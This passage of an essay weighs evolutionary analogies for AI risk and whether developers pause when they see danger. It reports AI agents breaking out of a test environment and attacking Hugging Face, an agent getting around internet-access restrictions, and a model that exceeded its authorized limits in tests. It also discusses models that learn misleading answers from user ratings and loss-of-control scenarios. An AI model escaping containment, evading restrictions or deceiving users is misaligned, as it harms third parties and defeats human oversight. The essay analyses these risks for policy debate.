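In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that an AI's apparent deception differs from deception in nature. A moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring if the markings fool predators, so the genes for them spread. He argues that once a language model is in use, its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

That may be true of a single model whose developer ignores how people respond to it, but it isn't generally true across versions. If users prefer answers that sound well supported but aren't, and the developer trains the next model on their ratings, misleading answers affect what the next model is like, even if the current model has no interest in the outcome.

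Boudry adds that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, and that viruses often become less deadly over time. But a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies out too. AI systems similarly depend on people as long as people run the power stations and make the chips. If machines took over that work, the comparison with parasites would be less reassuring. Even now, depending on people would not make AI systems foresee losing them.

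The two sides disagree more about how soon the danger might arrive than about what to do. Müller and colleagues say that uncertainty does not justify waiting when the worst outcome could be societal collapse. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, but he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* describes the team's proposals, which include controls on replication and changes to selection pressures that would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage.

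Such rules need a way to decide when a system has become too capable of evolving. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a risk assessment that covers the model and the software around it. A model that can't change itself might still be part of an evolving system if other software copies it, alters its instructions and keeps the most successful versions. In the market experiment, the model stayed the same and only the prompts evolved.

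### Do developers stop when they see danger?

Unlike flies and bacteria, AI developers can read warnings. Whether they can act on them while competing is partly an empirical question, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

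This is good evidence that competition can weaken a commitment to stop. A pause hurts a developer most when rivals are close behind, and the new policy no longer calls for one in that situation. But the revision doesn't show that Anthropic ever continued work that the old policy would have stopped. It also can't show what the company would do if it had clear evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

OpenAI's actions later in the year are evidence on the other side. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal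 tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

These decisions show that developers sometimes stop under competitive pressure. But the first pause was short and both pauses followed incidents, so they don't show that a developer would stop for a year because of a forecast. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight, since OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, though, because releasing a model that exceeds its authority could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

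The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can cause harm their developer didn't authorize. One reader of Boudry's essay also took it as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, but it doesn't show that the agents were evolving, which would require many generations of copies that passed on their differences. The attack was a failure of control, and if control is what separates breeding from wild evolution, such failures are the danger that matters most.

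A developer that stops alone may achieve nothing except losing its place to another. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised the question of how fast the industry as a whole should go. A letter can help developers act together by showing each that others share its concern, but it doesn't change what a developer gains by going ahead.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors could make it harder for a company to drop a safeguard unnoticed. But the accord has no legal force, so a company can abandon it when restraint puts it at a disadvantage. A rule with large enough penalties could remove the gain from unsafe development, much as workers in insect colonies remove the gain from laying eggs by eating the eggs other workers lay. That would work only if someone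 could detect violations and enforce the rule against every important developer.

The condition that nothing can stop the spread is therefore not fully met. People can foresee some of the dangers, and a developer can halt its own work. There is much less evidence that anyone can halt every developer's work for long. A stronger test would be a developer giving up a valuable lead for many months while its rivals continued, or all the leading developers stopping together in a way outsiders could verify.

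### A failure that leaves no survivors

Foresight matters more for AI than the history of life might suggest, because life could survive many local disasters. Aviation also survived its failures, and investigators studied each crash so that engineers could improve the next aircraft.

An AI disaster that ended human civilization would leave no survivors elsewhere to start again and no one to investigate. Suppose the chance of such a disaster were 1% a year. People would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and might take that as evidence that their precautions worked, but they would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century. They could learn little about the danger from a good record, just as they can learn little from the survival of life on Earth.

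Smaller failures can still teach people a great deal, as the attack on Hugging Face did. But people can learn this way only if a recoverable failure comes before the unrecoverable one and resembles it closely enough for them to recognize the warning.
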